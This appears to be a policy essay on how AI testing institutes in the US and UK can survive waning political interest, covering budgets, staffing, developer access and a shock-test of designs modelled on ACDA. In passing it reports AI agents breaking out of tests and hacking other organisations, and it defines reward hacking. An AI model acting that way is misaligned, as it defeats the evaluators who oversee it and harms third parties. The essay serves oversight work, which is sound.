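|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 22 | 20 | $0.7 million | 16 |
| $20 million | 44 | 39 | $1.4 million | 33 |
| $100 million | 220 | 196 | $6.8 million | 165 |

NIST's own request works out at a similar figure, about $472,000 for each new post, although NIST would pay lower salaries than IFP assumes and spend more on equipment and contracts.

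Computing is the least certain assumption, because testing an AI agent can mean running it for hours on one task and then repeating the task many times. Developers sometimes let an institute use their models for free, but an institute that depends on this has one more reason to stay on good terms with them.

With $10 million, an institute could put about five technical people on each of four subjects: cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, safeguards, and loss of control. Two resignations could then stop work on a subject. With $20 million, it could put about ten people on each and keep working if a team leader left. An institute with $100 million would have nearly twice the number of technical staff that DSIT reported for Britain.

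IFP thinks the US institute needs $26 million to do a limited version of its job and $84 million to do everything it was asked to do by Lutnick and in the AI Action Plan. IFP is campaigning for more funding, so its figures may be high, but the lower one is close to what the administration requested. NIST expects to publish eight evaluation reports in 2027 if it gets the requested increase and four if it doesn't. It set those targets before the White House told the institute to stop publishing.

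A flat budget weakens an institute slowly. If costs rise by 3 percent a year, the $20 million institute can afford 38 people after five years, down from 44.

### Annual funds, multi-year funds and fees

Annual funding lets a legislature respond quickly when a risk grows or an institute performs badly, but it makes it hard for the institute to offer four-year jobs or sign long contracts for computing. Multi-year funding solves both problems if the planned amounts don't change. DSIT warned that its figures were a guide and that it might move money between programmes. The government has since abolished DSIT, and the Institute for Government warned that moving staff and budgets would reduce productivity and risk losing expertise, according to Dods Political Intelligence's *Kanishka Narayan*.

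A multi-year plan can also fix a budget at the wrong level. DSIT set the £60 million in October 2025 to maintain the institute's existing work, before AI agents began breaking out of tests and hacking other organisations. A multi-year sum works best as a minimum that the government can add to.

American agencies can get some of the same protection if Congress lets them carry unspent money forward. In fiscal 2025 Congress gave NIST $51 million for AI, but NIST committed only $38 million of it and planned to use the rest the following year. NIST also had 81 AI posts that year but only the equivalent of 67 full-time staff. Extra money would have done little for NIST's testing if the agency could not hire more people.

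Fees from developers would give an institute income even if politicians lost interest. But there are only a few large developers. If six of them shared the cost of a $20 million institute equally, each would pay about $3.3 million, enough for seven employees. A director who expected a harsh report to drive one of them away would know that publishing it could mean losing about seven staff.

The danger is greatest when a company pays for each test and can stop asking for tests. If the law instead required every large developer to pay a levy, whether or not it submitted a model, the institute's income would not depend on a particular test result. The industry could still lobby to lower the levy. The US Food and Drug Administration, which has charged drug companies fees since 1992, has to negotiate performance targets with the industry before Congress renews the fees every five years. Congress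 also prevented the fees from simply replacing public money by making them conditional on the agency's public funding staying above a set level, and an AI institute would need the same condition.

IFP suggests two smaller sources of money. Other federal agencies could buy evaluations from the institute. Those agencies would then have a reason to defend it, but they would also influence what it tested. Congress could create a foundation to collect gifts for NIST from companies and charities. Gifts are a reasonable way to pay for fellowships but a poor way to pay testers, because donors can stop giving at any time.

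An institute should rely on public money for its core staff, with a multi-year minimum if the legislature will agree to one. Fees can pay for extra work, but losing them should never force the institute to drop a subject.

### How CISA lost a third of its staff

Congress established CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, by law in 2018. *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026) reports that nearly 1,000 employees, almost a third of the workforce, have been dismissed or have quit since Trump returned to office. They include the person most responsible for a programme that warns organisations about ransomware, software that criminals use to lock up data until the owner pays.

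CISA's acting director then planned to hire 300 people to fill the gaps, while the administration's 2027 budget proposed eliminating nearly 900 more posts. Few specialists would leave a secure job to join an agency facing further cuts, so cutting staff and rehiring later is slower and less certain than keeping them.

Concern about cybersecurity continued after the cuts to CISA's workforce. In August 2026 federal agencies were warning that attackers were using AI-generated tools against critical infrastructure. That month, Democratic members of Congress asked GAO to assess the effects of the cuts because they could not tell how CISA had replaced the lost knowledge. In September three House Democrats introduced a bill to make CISA assess whether it still had the people it needed. Starks (2026) reports in *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce* that members of both parties had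 voiced concern, but Republicans had approved some of the cuts.

CISA is an imperfect comparison, because it is far larger than any AI safety institute and had made enemies through its work on election misinformation. But losing staff would do more damage to a small institute. An institute with a $10 million budget that lost a third of its technical staff would lose six or seven people, possibly including everyone who understood a particular subject.

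CISA's founding law kept the agency open but did not prevent it from losing experts. A law for an AI institute could require the department to notify Congress before cutting technical posts by more than a tenth, and to report every quarter how many specialists had left. No law can stop people from resigning, but Congress would learn of the losses within months, while some specialists might still be willing to return.

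### Recruiting specialists and keeping them

A new institute is especially vulnerable to job cuts because most of its staff are new. In February 2025 NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people, including 74 postdoctoral researchers, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). The government was mainly targeting employees on probation, the trial period when a federal agency can most easily dismiss them. Fortune (2025) concluded that the institute was "effectively done for".

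That prediction was wrong, but by early 2026 NIST had lost more than 700 positions through resignations, deferred departures and other measures. Its Information Technology Laboratory, whose work on AI overlaps with the institute's, had lost about 89 people, leaving 289, according to CyberScoop (2026). An institute can reduce its exposure to staff cuts by filling some posts with experienced government scientists and spreading its recruitment over several years, so that only part of the staff is on probation at once.

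Pay is a constant difficulty. NIST's 2027 request would pay the new researchers and cyber specialists between about $144,000 and $169,000 a year, while leading AI companies pay several times as much. IFP recommends using NIST's existing powers to pay senior researchers above the normal federal limit. Special pay can cause resentment among colleagues and will never match a company's offer, but it can persuade someone who already wants to work in government and has a mortgage to pay. H.R. 9363 would limit the number of experts on special pay to 15, fewer than half of the technical staff at a $20 million institute.

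NIST requires the institute's employees to be American citizens and to work in person in Washington or San Francisco. The San Francisco office helps with hiring because many potential recruits already live nearby. The citizenship rule is understandable for secret work, but it excludes many of the field's researchers. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* also mentions guest researchers and collaborations with non-profits, which may let the institute work with some people it cannot employ.

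Secondments, in which another employer lends someone for a fixed period, bring in current knowledge quickly. In the United States, universities and some non-profits can lend staff to federal agencies, usually for up to two years at a time. But the lender can decline to renew a secondment once interest fades, and a person lent by an AI company may be reluctant to criticise that company. Career staff are slower to hire and may fall behind the technology, but they remember why a test works as it does and whom to call at each developer.

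Career staff should run the institute's secure computers and lead its teams, and secondees should be a minority in each team. Career staff should also be able to win promotion while staying in technical work, since the State Department's preference for diplomats helped drive out its arms control specialists after it absorbed ACDA.

### Deputies who can act

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department left the institute under NIST's director after Fall resigned in July 2026. The testers therefore had no leader with time to negotiate with developers, argue over a budget or approve a difficult report.

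An institute should have a career deputy who takes over automatically when the head leaves, with the head's full powers to sign agreements, hire staff and publish findings. Without those powers, decisions may wait a long time for a permanent head, as ACDA's staff found during its vacancies. The institute's rules could also give the department six months to appoint a new head.

A deputy who steps in as acting head offers limited protection against a hostile administration, which can move or overrule them. CISA's acting director lost the post in February 2026, and another took over. But most vacancies are due to delays or a failed search, and a deputy with full powers can keep the work going during them.

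### Why companies might stop sharing models

An institute with ample money and staff still cannot test an unreleased model unless the developer provides it. Access agreements in both countries are voluntary, so companies will honour them only while they benefit from doing so.

Companies that give safety institutes access to their models currently get free testing by people who may know things about weapons or cyberattacks that the companies do not. In March 2026 Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that the British institute had found a large number of vulnerabilities in AI models, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Cooperating also reassures the public about their products, and companies may hope it will make compulsory rules less likely.

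In a lull, developers gain less from offering reassurance, and compulsory rules are unlikely whether or not they cooperate. Giving an institute access still takes engineers' time, may delay a release, and may lead the institute to find something embarrassing. Free testing would then be the main reason to continue, and its value depends on how good the testers are. If an institute lost its best people, its tests would be less useful and developers would share less. The remaining staff would then have less interesting work and more reason to leave.

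The American institute, CAISI, may be more exposed to this than the British one. Transformer found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's published safety documents for several recent models listed vulnerabilities found by the British institute but none found by CAISI. This is suggestive, though the companies may have left out findings that CAISI gave them in confidence.

Secrecy further weakens developers' incentive to take part in testing. Under Executive Order 14409, developers cannot examine the classified tests or check that officials apply them equally to every company. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* argues that developers may therefore decide that taking part isn't worth their time, which would leave the government unable to test the models that worry it most.

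A company would probably not announce that it was withdrawing access to its models. It could start providing them three days before release instead of three weeks, or stop supplying versions without safeguards. Outsiders would struggle to notice either change. In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed the section of its website describing the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and did not explain why.

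To protect its access to models, an institute could sign agreements with developers that state how many days of access it will get and to which versions of the model, and that require six months' notice to withdraw. It could also publish a yearly table of the access each developer gave. Governments buy a great deal of AI and could make testing access a condition of large contracts. This would work on any company that wanted the business, even if the public had stopped worrying about AI.

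A law requiring developers to provide access to their models would be the strongest protection. But it might make developers less forthcoming, since a company could comply by supplying only the model, and testers often need help from the engineers who built it. A sensible law would set a minimum and leave room for voluntary cooperation beyond it.

An institute that lost all access could still test models after release, as well as models anyone can download, which would keep its staff in practice. But its findings would come too late to affect a release, and its work on downloadable models would concentrate on Chinese systems, as the US institute's published evaluations already do.

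### Expertise outside the institute

People elsewhere who know how to test models could help rebuild a weakened institute, and might defend it before it weakened.

**Universities** train future testers, and their researchers can keep working on a subject after ministers stop paying attention to it. Britain's institute pays for some of this work. The UK government announced a £5 million fund offering grants of up to £200,000, enough for at least 25 projects. However, few universities have access to unreleased models or secret information, and a government that loses interest in AI risk can stop the grants as easily as it can cut the institute.

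**Federally funded research centres** are a more secure reserve. Universities or non-profits run them under long-term government contracts, and they already have secure buildings and staff cleared for secret work. In a lull, their AI specialists could move to other defence projects and return later. A Federation of American Scientists proposal would have four of them, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check models against the government's classified tests. It suggests budgeting $30 million to $75 million for the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that, so this reserve would cost at least twice the US institute's current appropriation. The centres would also depend on the Defense Department for money and are badly placed to campaign for other organisations' budgets.

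Independent evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, can hire quickly and publish without a minister's approval. They have the same trouble getting access to models, and many rely on donors whose interest could fade along with the public's. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit evaluators, collect fees from developers who opted in, and choose which evaluator tested which company. Taking the choice away from developers would make evaluators less afraid of losing business after a harsh report. But a developer who disliked the system could opt out, most likely when public attention was low.

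**The international network** could preserve testing methods. Nine countries and the European Union held the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024, and members have since tested models together. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain and the United States had already dropped "safety" from their institutes' names, so removing it from the network's name probably made it easier for both to stay. If one member closed its institute, the others could keep shared tests up to date and help a successor learn to use them. They could not replace its staff or its access to secrets. Their access to American models can also depend on the US government, as Britain found in September 2026.

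Outside groups already lobby for the US institute. In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition that included Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund asked the House to fund NIST's AI work. OpenAI has also asked for more support. ACDA had much less outside help when the White House abandoned it. But CISA still lost its staff even though dozens of states and senior members of Congress objected to the cuts. Allies seem better at winning money in an ordinary budget year than at stopping an administration that is determined to make cuts.

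A large outside reserve can also weaken the case for the institute. Critics of both the Office of Technology Assessment and ACDA argued that others could do the agencies' work. The institute can respond by concentrating on work that outsiders cannot easily do, such as testing unreleased models with secret information, and paying universities and evaluators to do much of the rest.

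## Testing a design against a fall in concern

An institute's founders can work out in advance what would happen to it if the people in power stopped caring about AI risk. Much of the evidence for this comes from ACDA, so the first step is to decide how far its history applies to bodies that test AI models.

### How far ACDA can guide the test

ACDA is a single agency, and Congress eventually abolished it. Someone who studied only ACDA would see several ways an expert body can weaken, but could not tell which of them other bodies survive. The test's results are therefore tentative, but this limitation is not evidence that the institutes are more or less durable than ACDA was.

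The institutes should be somewhat more durable than ACDA because they mostly measure things, whereas ACDA argued for agreements and negotiated them. Critics accused ACDA of wanting treaties for their own sake, and that kind of charge is harder to make against a test score. The institutes' work is also steadier, since developers release new models whoever is in office, while ACDA's negotiators had little to do when a president did not want treaties. The advantage is modest, because Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment even though it only studied technologies.

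Dealing with companies instead of foreign governments probably makes the institutes less durable. A treaty can bind a country for decades, and its procedures can outlast the agency that helped write them. In 2013, fourteen years after ACDA closed, Holum pointed out that the Chemical Weapons Convention had made destroying Syria's chemical weapons much simpler. By contrast, a developer can quietly drop its agreement with an institute, and a test result loses much of its value when the next model comes out. Companies can also lobby the officials who set an institute's budget. Some currently lobby for a larger budget, but that could change.

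The last difference is timing. ACDA lost its independence after the Cold War, when many people thought its main work was finished, while public concern about AI was high in late 2026. This makes the institutes safer than ACDA was in the 1990s, at least for now. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a late September poll of 2,140 American adults, in which 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 percent too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Majorities of both Democrats (76 percent) and Republicans (54 percent) thought it was moving too fast. About eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control.

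An institute should not rely on these figures. People can worry about a subject when a pollster raises it but not care enough to change their vote. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* series uses an open question instead, and the answers can change quickly. The share of Americans who named an economic problem ranged from 24 to 38 percent between September 2025 and September 2026. In Labow's poll, 39 percent trusted neither party to handle AI well, so neither has much of a reputation on the subject to protect.

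The US institute lost two directors and stopped publishing most of its evaluations in 2026, even though concern about AI was high. ACDA's first two declines also came while arms control was a prominent issue. A useful test therefore has to cover active opposition as well as neglect.

### The procedure

The test applies three shocks to a design: a budget cut by half for three years, a head who opposes the mission, and a proposal to merge the body into its parent. ACDA experienced a version of each, although the budget cut the White House announced in 1973 was only about a third.

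For each shock, a legislator or auditor should answer four questions:

1. Who can impose it?
2. Who else must agree? Count only people who could refuse and might want to.
3. What would the body lose first?
4. How would outsiders find out? Count only disclosures that a law or formal rule requires, because nobody can rely on a leak.

The answers should come from laws, budget documents and past behaviour, not from officials' assurances. They lead to one of three judgements:

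- **Protected:** someone with a reason to refuse would have to agree to the shock, or the body could make up the loss itself.
- **Visible:** nobody could be relied on to stop the shock, but a law or rule would force someone to disclose it.
- **Exposed:** the design has neither defence.

The tables below cover ACDA in 1996, the US and UK institutes now, and the US institute under two proposed laws: H.R. 9363, in the version that went before the House Science Committee, and the U.S. House discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The tables show both laws as if Congress had passed the text unchanged and provided all the authorized money. "Thin" marks a judgement that rests on little evidence, usually because nobody has tried the clause or the institute has not yet faced a hostile government.

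### A halved budget for three years

| Design | Who can impose it, and who must agree | Lost first | How outsiders would know | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDA, 1996 | Congress, in a spending bill the president signs | Outside research | The published spending law | Visible (thin): Clinton could probably have stopped the cut only by vetoing other agencies' money too. |
| US institute now | The Commerce Department alone, or Congress | Whole subjects | NIST's budget request, if it lists the institute separately | Exposed: Congress set a ceiling of $10 million but no minimum. |
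| H.R. 9363 | The same as now | Depth in each subject | The Commerce Secretary's yearly report to Congress | Visible: the bill does not guarantee the money, but the report must give the center's budget. |
| Great American AI Act draft | Congress, though the director could charge fees to replace the money | Testing, because developers would need licensed auditors first | The director's yearly report to Congress | Protected (thin): fees could cover the center's full costs, but nobody has yet tried to set them. |
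| UK institute now | Ministers alone | Grants to outside researchers | The parent department's annual report, if it mentions the institute | Exposed (thin): the planned £60 million a year is a guide, and ministers can change it. |

The 1973 cuts reduced ACDA's contract research by a much larger percentage than its overall budget, which suggests that agencies usually cut outside research first. An agency can probably end a contract more easily than it can dismiss staff.

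The US institute has few contracts to cut, so it would soon have to cut staff. At about $454,000 per employee, the estimate used earlier, half of its $10 million appropriation would pay for 11 people. NIST's *Careers at CAISI* lists six teams and refers to 17 tasks from the AI Action Plan, so some tasks would have nobody working on them. Loss of control would be easy to drop because no team is devoted to it. The closest is the Agent Security team, whose work includes "reward hacking", in which an AI system exploits flaws in how people score its work.

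The table leaves out size, which also protects an institute. The center in H.R. 9363 could still employ about 22 people on half its authorized money, and the center in the larger draft could employ about 110. Half of the British institute's planned budget would be £30 million, more than three times the American institute's entire appropriation.

Three years is long enough to do lasting damage. ACDA took six or seven years to rebuild its staff after each of its first two declines, and an AI institute that took as long would miss many generations of models.

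### A head who opposes the mission

| Design | Who can impose it, and who must agree | Lost first | How outsiders would know | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDA, 1996 | The president, with the Senate's consent | Dissenting advice to the president | A public nomination and Senate vote | Visible: the Senate's majority in 1996 would probably have welcomed such a nominee. |
| US institute now | The administration alone | Findings that embarrass American companies | Leaks to the press | Exposed: the White House removed a director after four days without needing anyone's approval. |
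| H.R. 9363 | The Commerce Secretary alone | Published evaluations and direct advice to the National Security Council | The secretary's own yearly report | Exposed: the director may publish and may advise the council, but has no duty to do either. |
| Great American AI Act draft | The Commerce Secretary alone | Referrals of possible violations to the Attorney General | Required summaries of audit findings, and incident reports sent to state attorneys general who ask for them | Visible (thin): state officials could see serious incidents that the director ignored. |
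| UK institute now | Ministers alone | Warnings to the prime minister | Fewer publications and the departure of well-known researchers | Exposed (thin): no British government has yet chosen a head who opposed the institute's work. |

The evidence is strongest for the current US institute, where something close to this shock has already happened. The White House removed its director, Collin Burns, in April. Burns did not oppose the institute's mission, but an administration that can remove a director so easily can also appoint one who opposes it.

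The halt to publication in June 2026 shows how outsiders might respond. The press reported it and Senator Budd (2026) objected within weeks, but in November the institute was still withholding most of its evaluations. Disclosure gives an institute's supporters a chance to act, but they also need a way to put pressure on the people responsible.

Under the larger draft, large developers would have to retain a licensed auditor, as Cybersecurity Dive reports. If the director stopped issuing licences, companies that could not comply with the law would soon complain. Developers would have much less reason to complain if the director licensed lenient auditors and ignored what the careful ones found.

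### A merger into the parent

The US and UK institutes already belong to larger bodies, so a merger would mean losing their separate identity within those bodies. The US institute now reports directly to NIST's director. After a merger, its staff might work for the head of one of NIST's laboratories instead.

| Design | Who can impose it, and who must agree | Lost first | How outsiders would know | Judgement |
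|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDA, 1996 | Congress, with either the president's signature or two-thirds of both houses | Separate advice to the president | A public bill | Protected: Clinton vetoed a bill in April that would have made him abolish one foreign affairs agency. |
| US institute now | The Commerce Secretary alone | Its own head, then its agreements with developers | Usually 15 days' notice to the appropriations committees | Visible: the committees could object but could not block the merger. |
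| H.R. 9363 | Congress for five years, then the Commerce Secretary alone | Work that overlaps with NIST's laboratories | A public bill | Protected (thin): the secretary would have to keep a center, but could let it shrink. |
| Great American AI Act draft | Congress for three years, then the Commerce Secretary alone | Work unrelated to audits | A public bill | Protected (thin): the draft requires a center but does not specify where in the department it belongs. |
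| UK institute now | Ministers alone | Senior posts for specialists | An announcement, if ministers choose to make one | Exposed (thin): the institute's move to the Cabinet Office in 2026 needed no vote. |

H.R. 9363 would allow a secretary to merge the center gradually into NIST's laboratories. The bill directs the director to avoid unnecessary duplication of NIST's other AI work, and a secretary could use this clause to transfer projects to the laboratories one at a time. The bill also lets the secretary study whether to move the center to another Commerce agency or make it an agency of its own. The secretary would have to send Congress any such study within 30 days, but could shrink the center without doing one.

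ACDA's result shows a weakness in the test. An auditor in the summer of 1996 would have judged the agency protected because of Clinton's recent veto. But in April 1997, the White House announced that the State Department would absorb ACDA. The auditor would have correctly identified whose consent Congress needed but wrongly assumed that Clinton would keep refusing.

Every "protected" judgement therefore needs a fifth question: what would the person who can refuse accept in return for agreeing? For Clinton, it was probably a Senate vote on the Chemical Weapons Convention. A future president or committee chair might give up an AI institute in exchange for a bill unrelated to AI.

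### When the shocks combine

An institute may face a second shock while it is still dealing with the first. Holum blames the failure of ACDA's merger into the State Department on such a sequence. A senior official was hostile to part of the mission, the Secretary of State was indifferent, and the department's managers then pushed through changes they had wanted since the merger talks. David Obey, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, tried to interest Secretary Rice in an alternative plan, but Holum says she never responded. The reorganization went ahead even though Obey's committee controlled the department's money.

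The auditor should therefore run the test again with a hostile head already in place. Both proposed laws do worse on the second run. Under H.R. 9363, the secretary who appointed the head would also write the report that is supposed to reveal a budget cut. Under the larger draft, the director would write the report and decide whether to charge fees. A hostile director could choose not to charge them, and the center would lose its protection against a halved budget.

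The larger draft also has a timing problem. The director would have to set fees through a formal rule, which requires public notice and comment and could take many months. The center's legal authority would end after three years, so a three-year cut that began at the start could last until then.

### Warning signs in their probable order

This order is an informed guess based mainly on ACDA and the US institute. Some signs may appear together or not at all.

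1. **Money for outside research shrinks.** ACDA's spending on it peaked in fiscal 1966, three years before the agency began to lose its chairs in interagency groups. A fall can also mean that a large project has ended.
2. **Other agencies make plans without the institute.** ACDA began losing its chairs in 1969. The executive order of June 2026 created a new process for testing models and did not mention the US institute.
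3. **Awkward findings stop appearing.** The White House told the US institute to pause its public reports on models a week after that order.
4. **The top job stays empty, or goes to someone with another full-time job.** Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reported in July that NIST's director would also be the institute's acting head.
5. **Hiring stops.** On 30 September 2026, all six of the US institute's teams were listed as not hiring, although NIST had asked for money for 34 more posts there. That was the last day of the financial year, when an agency may be waiting for its next budget, so a listing that stayed the same well into 2027 would be stronger evidence.
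6. **Experienced staff leave, and outsiders take their business elsewhere.** The Stimson Center saw both at ACDA in 1992. For an AI institute, the equivalent would be developers taking their unreleased models to another agency first.
7. **Someone formally proposes a merger or closure.** ACDA had a little over four years left when the State Department proposed absorbing it in late 1994.

A rising budget can hide an agency's decline. The Stimson Center noted that ACDA had recently received modest increases even though its influence was falling and experienced people were leaving.

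The US institute showed the second through fifth signs within about four months in 2026, while ACDA's comparable decline took years. The institute probably declined faster because it was small and had no founding law, though one turbulent summer could also exaggerate the trend. ABC News reports that staff have also left but doesn't say how many.

The British institute shows none of these signs clearly. It had an interim director for many months but filled the post in August 2026, and its fund for outside alignment research has grown.

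Outsiders can check most of the early signs every few months by reading new executive orders, the institute's list of publications and its careers page. Staff departures are harder to track in the United States because NIST does not publish a headcount for the institute.
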